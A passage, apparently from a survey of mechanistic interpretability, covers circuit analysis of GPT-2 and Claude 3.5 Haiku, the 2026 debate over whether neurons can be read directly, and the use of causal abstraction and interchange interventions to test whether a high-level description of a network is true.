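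The full circuit of 26 heads reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference, falling short by 0.46. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1%. The circuit also passed completeness tests in which the researchers removed random heads or whole classes of heads. However, a search for the most damaging combinations found one whose removal left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, almost as much as the entire logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup heads differed from the model by only 0.1, but simpler tests showed that it was incomplete, so faithfulness alone would have favored the worse explanation.

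If the model finds the answer by discarding a repeated name, as the circuit suggests, repeating both names should confuse it. Adding a sentence that mentioned Mary, the correct answer, raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding one that mentioned John, the name already repeated, lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit. They also left the MLP blocks intact, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are ablated.

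Researchers still use the task as a testbed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because GPT-2 small gets some prompts wrong, about a fifth in that study.

### Tracing a two-step question

The indirect-object circuit copies a name that is already in the sentence. Many answers also require knowledge stored in the weights, and there the MLP blocks are harder to leave out. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, included them in a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their main tool was the attribution graph, a diagram of how features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, sets out the method:

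1. Train a "replacement model" in which learned features stand in for the MLP neurons. The version for Haiku had 30 million features, few of them active at a time.
2. Run it on one prompt. Add "error nodes" for the gaps between its activations and the original's, and copy the original's attention patterns as fixed quantities.
3. Draw the active features as nodes and their effects on one another as edges, and remove those that contribute little.
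4. Label the features from the texts that activate them, and group those with related meanings.
5. Test the resulting hypothesis by changing the same features in the original model.

Haiku answers "Austin" when given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes saying the name of a capital. The Texas features and this group both promote saying "Austin".

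Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before intervening in the original model:

| Change to the network | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weaken and "say a capital" barely changes. The model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "capital" features | "Say a capital" weakens and Texas barely changes |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | The model completes the sentence with something that is not a capital |
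| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from the same question asked about Oakland. If Haiku had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, replacing the Texas features with them would not have produced Sacramento. The swap also shows that later steps can use an intermediate result from a different question. But the graph contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route. The swap shows that the two-step route can determine the answer, but not how much the shortcut normally contributes.

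Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Error nodes mark computation that no one can interpret. The replacement model may also reach the right output through steps that the original model doesn't take, so the researchers gave most weight to changes in the original model's answers.

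The method also cannot explain the attention patterns, because it copies them. A graph of the indirect-object sentence could show information about Mary reaching the output, but not why the name movers attended to Mary instead of John. In another of the 2025 examples, Haiku worked backwards from an answer the user suggested, and the graph did not show why the model had attended to the suggestion.

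The absence of a feature is also hard to interpret. When Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words, such as "rabbit" and "habit", were often active before the line began. Suppressing "rabbit" led the model to write a line ending in "habit". The network planned the rhyme itself, with no planner in any surrounding program. But Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems. In the others, either the model had not planned or the replacement model had failed to capture the features.

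### Deciding when to break a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces in much more detail how Haiku predicts line breaks. Emails, source code and old documents often have lines of limited width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict where each line will end, but its input tokens come without character counts. When Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku placed the breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

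In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", takes ten characters with its space and full stop, but only eight remain, so the model should start a new line.

Counting begins in the first layer, where several attention heads each produce a rough estimate. Near the start of a line, a head attends only to the last line break. After a certain number of tokens, its attention spreads to the tokens since the break. The head converts this pattern into a character count, at about four characters per token. For example, a head that attends only to the break for 4 tokens and has a range of 8 more would contribute an estimate of 4 × 4 = 16 characters at first, and (4 + 8) × 4 = 48 once the break was out of range. Each head also corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Different heads cover different ranges, and the sum of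 their estimates is much more precise than any single estimate. The estimate from five heads in the first layer had an R² of 0.93 (1 would be perfect), and using 11 heads from the first two layers raised it to 0.97.

The residual stream represents the count as a position along a curve that twists through six dimensions. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable counts would need either very large activations or very small gaps between neighbours. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart with activations of similar overall strength, and a linear operation can rotate the curve.

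The rotation is how the model detects the approaching end of the line. Line breaks carry a similar curve for the width of the line they close. Let c(i) be the vector for a current count i, and w(k) the vector for a width k. A "boundary head" compares them with the score

(W_Q c(i)) · (W_K w(k)),

where W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce the head's queries and keys. The score is highest when k is slightly greater than i, so the head attends to the earlier line break just as the current line is running out. One such head is not enough. The output of one of them is similar with 5 characters left and with 17. Others respond most at different distances, and together they distinguish the cases.

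The network's late layers represent the number of characters left on the line and the length of the expected next word along roughly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary fitted to average activations distinguished real line ends from other positions with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by removing the six-dimensional space that holds the count. Predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break, and changed little otherwise. In a more targeted test, they kept the text the same and replaced the count on the last two tokens with the average activations for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line.

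They also looked for inputs that would mislead the mechanism. Some of the counting heads attend to the marker "@@", which can indicate a new place to start counting in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminium text, without changing the line's length, drew attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs tested had only a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or separators, and the disruption tended to be greater when a pair shifted the heads' attention more. This pattern is hard to explain as a general disturbance from odd characters.

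Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism by patching and by training probes, which are simple models that predict a quantity from activations. They made little progress because they did not yet know which quantities to look for. A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, even though the network represents the count on a curve, so a successful probe can be misleading about how a network represents a quantity.

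Gurnee and colleagues started from the features in the attribution graph. Ten of these features, each active over part of the range, together approximate the counting curve. They consider the features and the curve both correct descriptions, but say that splitting the curve into features imposes a "complexity tax" on the explanation. So a circuit that passes its tests may not be the only correct account, or the simplest.

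Much remains unexplained even for this task, including how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width. It is also unclear how widely the geometry applies. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for it in three open models, using bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers. Similar curves appeared when the model could compute the quantity from the tokens. Tasks that required combining information across positions or extracting meaning produced higher-dimensional or incoherent representations. *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* recovered position features for line width in open models, but found that automatically written labels often failed to describe the features' role in counting. The counts in Haiku also seem far removed from anything the model might say, and they normally stay outside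 the J-space, the set of activations built from directions that make a model more likely to say particular words.

### The dispute over neurons

Attribution graphs rely on a second network because researchers had concluded that neurons were too tangled to study directly. Several groups challenged that conclusion in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from MLP neurons are as sparse as those built from learned features. They traced the same kind of city, state and capital question through small sets of neurons, and changed the answer by steering those neurons.

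In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, rejecting superposition as the explanation for the original evidence. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find that evidence in 2019. It was a circuit in which an image model seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons. When Cammarata re-examined the circuit, no later neuron read that combination of neurons, so the network was not using it to store anything. After changes to Inception v1's design that kept its size and training data the same, Cammarata could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer, up from almost none.

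Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons that expand to related patterns during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative sides of its activation. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says they depend on the threshold for counting an activation and on what counts as one job.

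Whether a neuron looks polysemantic can depend on whether researchers examine what activates it or what it adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined both. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to text about the Gospel writer John, so it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. In both cases, though, it makes the model more likely to say "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The study also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact.

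Even if neurons are readable, there may be too many of them for a short explanation. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supported Cammarata's case with evidence that only a small share of neurons matters for each token. In the one model tested for this, keeping the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in use raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

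Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), notes that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A neuron's description may fit ordinary text well and still fail in those situations. In practical tests, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

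The 2026 evidence weakens the case for always translating a network into learned features before analyzing its circuits. Circuits built from neurons need no replacement model and have no error nodes. But using neurons would not combine thousands of separate circuits into a single account.

### From single circuits to organisation

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes "model cognition at different levels of abstraction". Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

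Lindsey's reasons are largely practical. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so overseers learn less from reading their output. After an incident, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. A complete list of neurons or features would be a slow way to answer such questions, though these reasons do not show that a full decomposition is impossible.

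Such a list would not by itself describe the structure that different computations share. In the pen-and-paper addition system, a record of one sum shows which rules produced the answer. Circuit analysis has provided comparable evidence about networks in the indirect object, state capital and line break examples. But even thousands of addition records would not describe the memories and the loop that all additions share, unless someone compared the records to look for them.

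Lindsey and colleagues began making such comparisons in 2025. In most of their graphs, features near the input represent words, those in the middle represent more abstract concepts, and those near the output promote particular tokens. On almost every prompt, several mechanisms ran in parallel, and some of them competed. These patterns come from prompts on which the method worked, and they don't identify parts with stable roles.

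The same components can also appear in different mechanisms. Researchers first described induction heads as a way of continuing repeated sequences, but in the indirect-object circuit they help signal the position of a name. A catalogue of circuits would list them under both tasks without settling whether they are a general part of the network or whether two otherwise separate mechanisms happen to use them.

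## When a high-level description is true of a network

When we call induction heads a general part of a network that two mechanisms both use, we describe the network at a higher level than a diagram of either mechanism does. A description at that level leaves out most of what the network computes, so it can't be accurate in the way a copy of the weights is, and we need another standard for whether it is true. The most exact standard in use compares interventions. A change to the network should have the effect that the description predicts for the corresponding change in its own terms. Cognitive scientists faced a similar question earlier, when they asked how a psychological theory relates to the brain.

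### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which to analyse a system that processes information. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, apply them to trained networks:

- Computational theory: the system's goal, as a mapping from inputs to outputs.
- Representations and algorithms: how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other.
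- Implementation: how a physical or software medium realises those representations and steps.

For pen-and-paper addition, the computational theory is that the system takes two numbers and returns their sum. The algorithm adds decimal digits one column at a time and carries. Adding 38 to 47 by counting up one at a time would fit the same computational theory but use a different algorithm. The implementation might be pencil marks or transistors.

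In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner place mechanistic interpretability at the middle level because it describes a sequence of operations and ignores engineering details. But a circuit also involves a claim about implementation. For example, the account of the indirect-object circuit contains both an algorithm and a list of the attention heads that carry it out.

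An architectural description also belongs at the middle level, but it covers more than a single algorithm. ADD, CARRY and WRITE make up an algorithm for one task, while the working memory and the loop are available to any algorithm that runs on the same system. Marr's scheme has no separate level for these shared resources, but Pylyshyn placed them between the program and the hardware.

Davies and Khakzar point out that it is easy to apply the levels to a network without learning anything specific about it. Someone could call the activation vectors its representations and a run from input to output its algorithm, but that would be true of every network. They therefore separate semantic interpretation, which identifies the properties a network represents, from algorithmic interpretation, which identifies the operations it performs on them. A claim that a network has a shared store for the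 current topic needs both, since it is about what the store holds and which processes read it.

### Mechanism sketches and independent explanations

Suppose that the claim about the topic store correctly predicts how the network behaves, but nobody knows which activations hold the topic. Philosophers of psychology disagree about whether such a claim already explains anything. Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that it would be the beginning of an explanation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

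1. To explain a capacity is to show how a system's parts, their activities and their organisation produce it.
2. A functional analysis divides a capacity into simpler ones, such as storing, comparing and retrieving, and says little about the parts that have them.
3. Something in the system must still have those simpler capacities. An analysis that includes a store is true only if some set of components does the storing, so facts about the components can refute it.
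4. A functional analysis is therefore an incomplete description of a mechanism, or a "mechanism sketch". It becomes a full explanation as researchers fill in what is missing.

Daniel Weiskopf defended the independence of psychological explanation in the same year:

1. A good explanation captures real causal structure. It says correctly what would happen if conditions changed, and so helps people to control the outcome.
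2. Models in cognitive psychology can do this with functional parts alone. A model of how people sort objects into categories, for example, may correctly predict what happens when they attend to different properties.
3. The parts of such a model need not match the parts of the brain one to one. A function can extend over many structures, and a structure can serve many functions.
4. Such a model can therefore be a complete explanation of its kind, whether or not anyone finds a mechanism with matching parts.

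Both sides want an explanation to get the causes right. They disagree mainly over the third premise, which concerns how closely functional parts have to correspond to structural ones. On Piccinini and Craver's view, the claim about the topic store is incomplete until someone finds the activations that hold the topic and the heads that read them. Weiskopf's view allows that the claim could be complete even if the topic depended on activity throughout the network.

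Trained networks give some support to each position. Features often extend over many neurons, which is roughly what Weiskopf's third premise implies. But while a psychologist may have to leave gaps in a sketch because the brain is hard to measure, researchers who have a network's weights can read and set every activation. It is therefore harder to excuse a description of a network when nobody has looked for the parts. The two positions are closer if a direction in activation space counts as a part.

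In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) accept that the field is looking for mechanisms but deny that the lowest level of description has priority. Mechanisms contain other mechanisms. For example, a neuron's firing is a simple activity in an account of a brain circuit, and a more detailed account can explain the firing by ion channels. Similarly, copying the name can be one step in a diagram of a language model and a pattern of queries, keys and values in a more detailed diagram.

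Williams and colleagues also question the search for a single correct way to divide a network into parts. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large set of features, may learn coarser or finer ones depending on its training settings. This "feature splitting", which many researchers treat as a fault in the method, is a fault only if the network being studied has one true set of features. Williams and colleagues would instead judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Researchers with different purposes may then prefer different descriptions, though a description at any level can still be wrong about what an intervention will do.

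Davies and Khakzar are more troubled by having several explanations. They argue that if removing property A and removing property B change a network's behaviour equally, the experiment can't show which property was responsible. They also noted in 2024 that circuit researchers working on real language models had always specified the algorithm in advance, and could miss one that nobody had thought of. The attribution graphs of 2025 partly removed that limit, because researchers label and group the active features after the method has found them. Researchers still need a way to check the resulting description.

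### Matching interventions

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) give a formal way to check whether a high-level description is true of a network. They treat both the network, L, and the proposed algorithm, H, as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from the others. The network's variables are its inputs, activations and outputs, while the algorithm's are quantities a person can understand, such as "the sum so far".

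An alignment between L and H has two components:

- For each variable X in H, a group of network variables Π_X, called a cell. Cells cannot overlap, and any network variables that the algorithm ignores go into a leftover cell.
- For each X, a map π_X that converts the activations in its cell into a value of X. Every value of X must correspond to some possible activations.

The maps together translate a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. Write τ for this translation, and ω(i) for the intervention on the algorithm that corresponds to an intervention i on the network. Then H is a constructive abstraction of L if, for every i that has a counterpart,

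τ(result of L under i) = result of H under ω(i).

In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

Three operations are enough to build any alignment: ignoring variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the last with an example from philosophy, a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would also have pecked at scarlet. A description that merges the shades of red is less detailed but explains the pecking better. So a high-level description can omit a great deal and still be exactly true by this standard, as long as the omitted detail makes no difference to the effects it describes.

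Nobody can try every intervention on a large network, so researchers use interchange interventions:

1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations in a cell.
2. Run it on another input, the base, but overwrite that cell with the recorded activations.
3. Make the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and compare the two outputs.

The first two steps are activation patching. The third adds an explicit prediction of what the output should become. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the proportion of swaps for which the outputs agree:

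IIA = (swaps with matching outputs) / (swaps tried).

When the base and source are the same input, IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. When they differ, IIA also tests whether the cell plays X's role in the algorithm. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, counts each matching swap as one piece of evidence for the hypothesis. IIA is a weaker check than the definition because it compares only outputs, and only on the swaps that someone has tried.

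A cell made of whole neurons is often too crude. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which two neurons hold two yes-or-no values along axes tilted by 20°, so replacing the activation of one neuron disturbs both values. Rotating the activations back by 20° gives each value its own coordinate. The researcher can then swap one value, undo the rotation and let the network continue. Nobody knows the right rotation for a real network beforehand, so distributed alignment search learns it by gradient descent, adjusting it until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

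In 2023, researchers applied this method to the language model Alpaca-7B. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) reports that they found alignments with algorithms that had two true-or-false variables.

An alignment also includes a claim about where the network represents each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that two models can agree exactly under corresponding interventions without settling that location. An architectural description has to settle it, because a researcher can't say that two tasks use the same store without knowing where the store is in each.

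### Two ways to add three numbers

A network that adds three numbers, a + b + c, illustrates what the swap contributes. It might compute a + b and then add c, or compute b + c and then add a. In this example, the base input is (2, 3, 4) and the source input is (5, 1, 2).

| | If the network stores a + b | If the network stores b + c |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output for the base | 5 + 4 = 9 | 2 + 7 = 9 |
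| Ordinary output for the source | 6 + 2 = 8 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| Stored value taken from the source | 6 | 3 |
| Output for the base after the swap | 6 + 4 = 10 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

Both accounts fit the network's ordinary behaviour on every input, so testing more sums would not distinguish them, but the swap does. If the output becomes 10, the cell plays the role of a + b, and if it becomes 5, that of b + c.

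A researcher who assigns a + b to a cell that holds b + c also cannot define the map π, because a function cannot convert the same activation into two different values. The inputs (2, 3, 4) and (5, 3, 4) both leave a 7 in that cell, but a + b is 5 for the first and 8 for the second.

The choice of swaps also matters. If the source is (5, 1, 7) instead, the first account predicts 6 + 4 = 10 and the second predicts 2 + 8 = 10, so the experiment can't distinguish them. The predictions match whenever a and c differ by the same amount between source and base. If every number is a random digit from 0 to 9, this happens in 6.7% of swaps, so the wrong account would have an IIA of 6.7%. On a task with only two possible answers, a wrong account could easily reach 50%. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory does not specify which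 interventions to evaluate. An IIA figure therefore means little without the score a rival description would get on the same swaps.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

In the adding example, the activation in the cell is the stored number. In practice, researchers have to learn the map from activations to variables, and the definition doesn't require that map to be a rotation. Because networks contain many nonlinear operations, a network might store a variable in a form that no rotation can isolate. The obvious remedy is to allow more flexible maps.

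Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, without any limit on the map, the test becomes empty. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves it, in the sense that interchange interventions test, given these assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
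- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The rough reason is that the activations identify the input if every input produces different activations. A sufficiently flexible map can look up the value that the algorithm's variable would have on that input and put it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, that coordinate holds the value from the source input, and the other coordinates hold everything else from the base input. The map must then convert this combination back into activations, and it can use whichever activations make the later layers produce the answer the algorithm requires. The map therefore computes the algorithm, while the network only encodes the inputs and produces the outputs.

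Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a small three-layer network was given two pairs of items and learned to answer "true" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the algorithm that first compares the items in each pair had a much lower IIA at the third layer than earlier in the network. With nonlinear maps, its IIA was almost perfect at every layer, and it exceeded 80% even for untrained networks with random weights.

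They repeated the experiment with the indirect-object task and Pythia, a family of open language models. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map achieved near-perfect IIA both before and throughout training.

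The theorem revives a worry raised by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that, on a naive view of computation, almost any physical object runs almost any program, because the object's states can always be paired with the program's. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) explains that philosophers presumed causal and counterfactual requirements would avoid this result. Agreement under interchange interventions is a requirement of that kind, yet an unrestricted map can satisfy it.

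One reply is that a map can exist even if no one can learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues grant this, and call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another set, IIA was low. But their other maps worked on test examples left out of training. Testing a map on new inputs similar to the training examples is therefore a weak safeguard, and testing its predictions on a different kind of input is better.

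### What a restricted map restores

The more common reply is to restrict the map. Sutter and colleagues compared three types:

| Map | What it assumes about the network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each variable has its own neurons | Generally the lowest IIA |
| Linear | Each variable has its own set of directions | In Pythia, IIA roughly follows the network's own progress on the task |
| Nonlinear | A variable may take any form | IIA near 100%, often even in networks that cannot do the task |

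If the map must be linear, a description can fail the test again. A linear map can't assign an arbitrary answer to each input, so a high score depends much more on how the network has organised its activations. The score can also be high at one layer and low at another, so it again gives information about where in the network the description applies. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps came close to perfect IIA only after full training.

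Restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, though, and an experiment that relies on this assumption can't also establish it. If a linear map fails, the network may lack the variable or may store it nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to see the Pythia results as support for linear storage, but said they could not justify this formally. Their linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may itself learn part of the task.

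If the map is restricted to linear operations, a variable must have its own space, but its values can form any shape inside that space. For example, the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for its character count lies in a space that a linear map can isolate, and the map π can then read the count from it.

Researchers had the same argument earlier about probes, because a powerful probe may memorise the answers instead of finding them in the network. Sutter and colleagues list proposed remedies, including measuring how much a probe can memorise and reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, but say that researchers never settled the debate. Two practical controls for alignment maps follow from their results. Researchers can report how complex a map has to be before it succeeds. They can also fit the same type of map to an untrained copy of the network and give weight only to the difference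 in scores.

An architectural description also requires each part to have a stable role, so the same cell and the same map should work in every task that uses the part. There is no reason to expect a map that looks up answers for one task to work in another. If a researcher has to fit a new map for each task, the evidence fits a separate variable in each task equally well. Most work on causal abstraction has not established such a stable role. Davies and Khakzar observed in 2024 that the existing studies used toy models or intervened in only one layer, and the Pythia experiments also intervened in a single middle layer. Intervening in one layer can reveal a variable but provides little evidence about the routes between parts.

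### Several explanations that pass

Even a linear map doesn't guarantee a unique answer. A third network adds a, b and c by carrying them in three separate neurons and summing them in one step, without first computing a + b or b + c. On the base input, its activations are (2, 3, 4).

To test the account that the network stores a + b, we swap along the direction that weights the first two neurons equally. The sum of those neurons is 5 for the base and 6 for the source, so the swap adds 0.5 to each. The activations become (2.5, 3.5, 4), and the output is 10, as the account predicts. For b + c, the sum of the last two neurons falls from 7 to 3, so the swap subtracts 2 from each. The activations become (2, 1, 2), and the output is 5, as the other account predicts. Both accounts score 100% on every possible swap.

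Replacing only the first neuron's activation with its source value also gives a predictable result, 5 + 3 + 4 = 12, so a is available separately in this network. No swap could reliably have this effect in a layer that holds only a + b and c, because inputs beginning (5, 1) and (4, 2) would give the same a + b. Saying that a network has combined two numbers and discarded the originals is therefore a stronger claim than saying it has a direction for their sum, and it needs an additional test.

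Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common such ambiguity is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in different ways, for instance by

(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)

or by

(x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x).

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They tested only two candidate algorithms, which have the same inputs and outputs but different intermediate values. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. When they instead started by looking for circuits, they found 85 subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. On average, each subnetwork had about 536 consistent interpretations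 as a set of logic gates.

The median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Learning many tasks might also reduce the number in language models, but nobody can list every alignment in a model of that size. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, which was larger than the logic-gate networks.

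The totals somewhat overstate the problem because they count the same algorithm in two sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations. A network may contain two copies of an algorithm, as GPT-2 small has backup heads for copying names, and then both explanations are correct about part of the network. The more serious problem is that different algorithms pass the same test on the same network.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who wants to predict or control a network might likewise be equally satisfied with either of two explanations that work. Williams and colleagues also accept several decompositions, but their view applies most naturally to descriptions that differ in purpose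 or level of detail. Méloux and colleagues found conflicting explanations even when purpose and level of detail were the same.

A researcher could also claim only what all the successful alignments have in common. For the third adding network, the claim would be that the output depends on the sum of three separately available numbers, with the order of addition left unspecified. Similarly, according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), proofs that data can identify a hidden structure generally identify a class of hidden states that share certain relations, rather than a single state.

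*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) attributes part of the trouble to treating low-level components as if they were the variables of a high-level explanation. Méloux and colleagues also favour stricter criteria. They recommend accounting for all of the network's states, including those an explanation leaves out, and combining several kinds of evidence. They say that choosing the simplest explanation would not be enough, because in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation.

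Makelov and colleagues warned that a swap can succeed by activating a dormant pathway, one that the network doesn't normally use, and so give a false picture of how the network works. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the network. Méloux and colleagues think the two sides had different goals. The reply may be good enough for steering a model's output. But an architectural description concerns the parts that the network uses in ordinary operation, so a part that works only when a researcher activates it doesn't support the description. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* recommends that researchers state their assumptions openly, including the assumption that patching activates no dormant circuit.

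### Equivalent interpretations

If several descriptions fit one network, it may be easier to ask whether two networks work in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require anyone to say what that way is. Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They approximate this as follows:

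1. Make variants of each network by changing components outside the circuit for the task. These changes should leave the algorithm intact.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation can convert one network's activations into another's.
3. Count how often each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network.

If f is the proportion of comparisons in which a network is closer to its own variant, the score, called congruity, is

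congruity = 1 − |2f − 1|.

When the two networks are as close to each other as to their own variants, f is about one half and congruity is about 1. When each network is always closer to its own variant, f is 1 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy could hardly distinguish them. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so it also reflected broad similarities between algorithms.

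They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task. Earlier circuit studies had found that models within each family use the same circuit, while the two families use different ones. Congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. If this holds more widely, researchers could work out an explanation on a small model, such as the 160-million-parameter Pythia, and apply it to a large one, such as the 2.8-billion-parameter version. But models in the same family also share a design and training data, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use, so the experiment with known algorithms gives better evidence for the method.

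The test still depends on the assumptions behind causal abstraction. It measures similarity through linear transformations, so it may miss a shared algorithm that two networks encode in nonlinearly different ways. Researchers also need to have identified a circuit, so that they know which components to change when making variants. But they can use the test to compare networks, or tasks, before anyone has a satisfactory description of either.

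Comparing tasks bears more directly on architecture. Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 for tokens in general and significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend more on grammar. Articles and prepositions scored about the same as tokens in general. These results are consistent with GPT-2 using some of the same grammatical processing in both tasks. But a congruity score doesn't identify which components the tasks share, and similar activations could also come from separate components that do similar work.

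## Rules and symbols inside a transformer

If GPT-2 uses some of the same grammatical processing in two tasks, the shared parts might resemble those built into Soar and ACT-R: variables, rules that work on whatever the variables hold, and a way to bind a value to a role. Even if a transformer's weights can express these parts, training may not produce them.

Take a rule for working out who has the book after "X gives Y a book". It has to work for any two people. Inside a transformer, the evidence for each part would look like this:

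- Variable: a pattern of activation stands for a role, such as the recipient, and stays the same whichever name fills the role. Replacing it with the pattern for another role changes the answer accordingly.
- Rule: a step in the computation depends on the roles and not on particular words, so it also works for words that never occurred together in training.
- Binding: a temporary link connects a role to its value in the current text. Changing the link makes the model answer with a different item from that text, although nobody has inserted that item.

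### A production system compiled into weights

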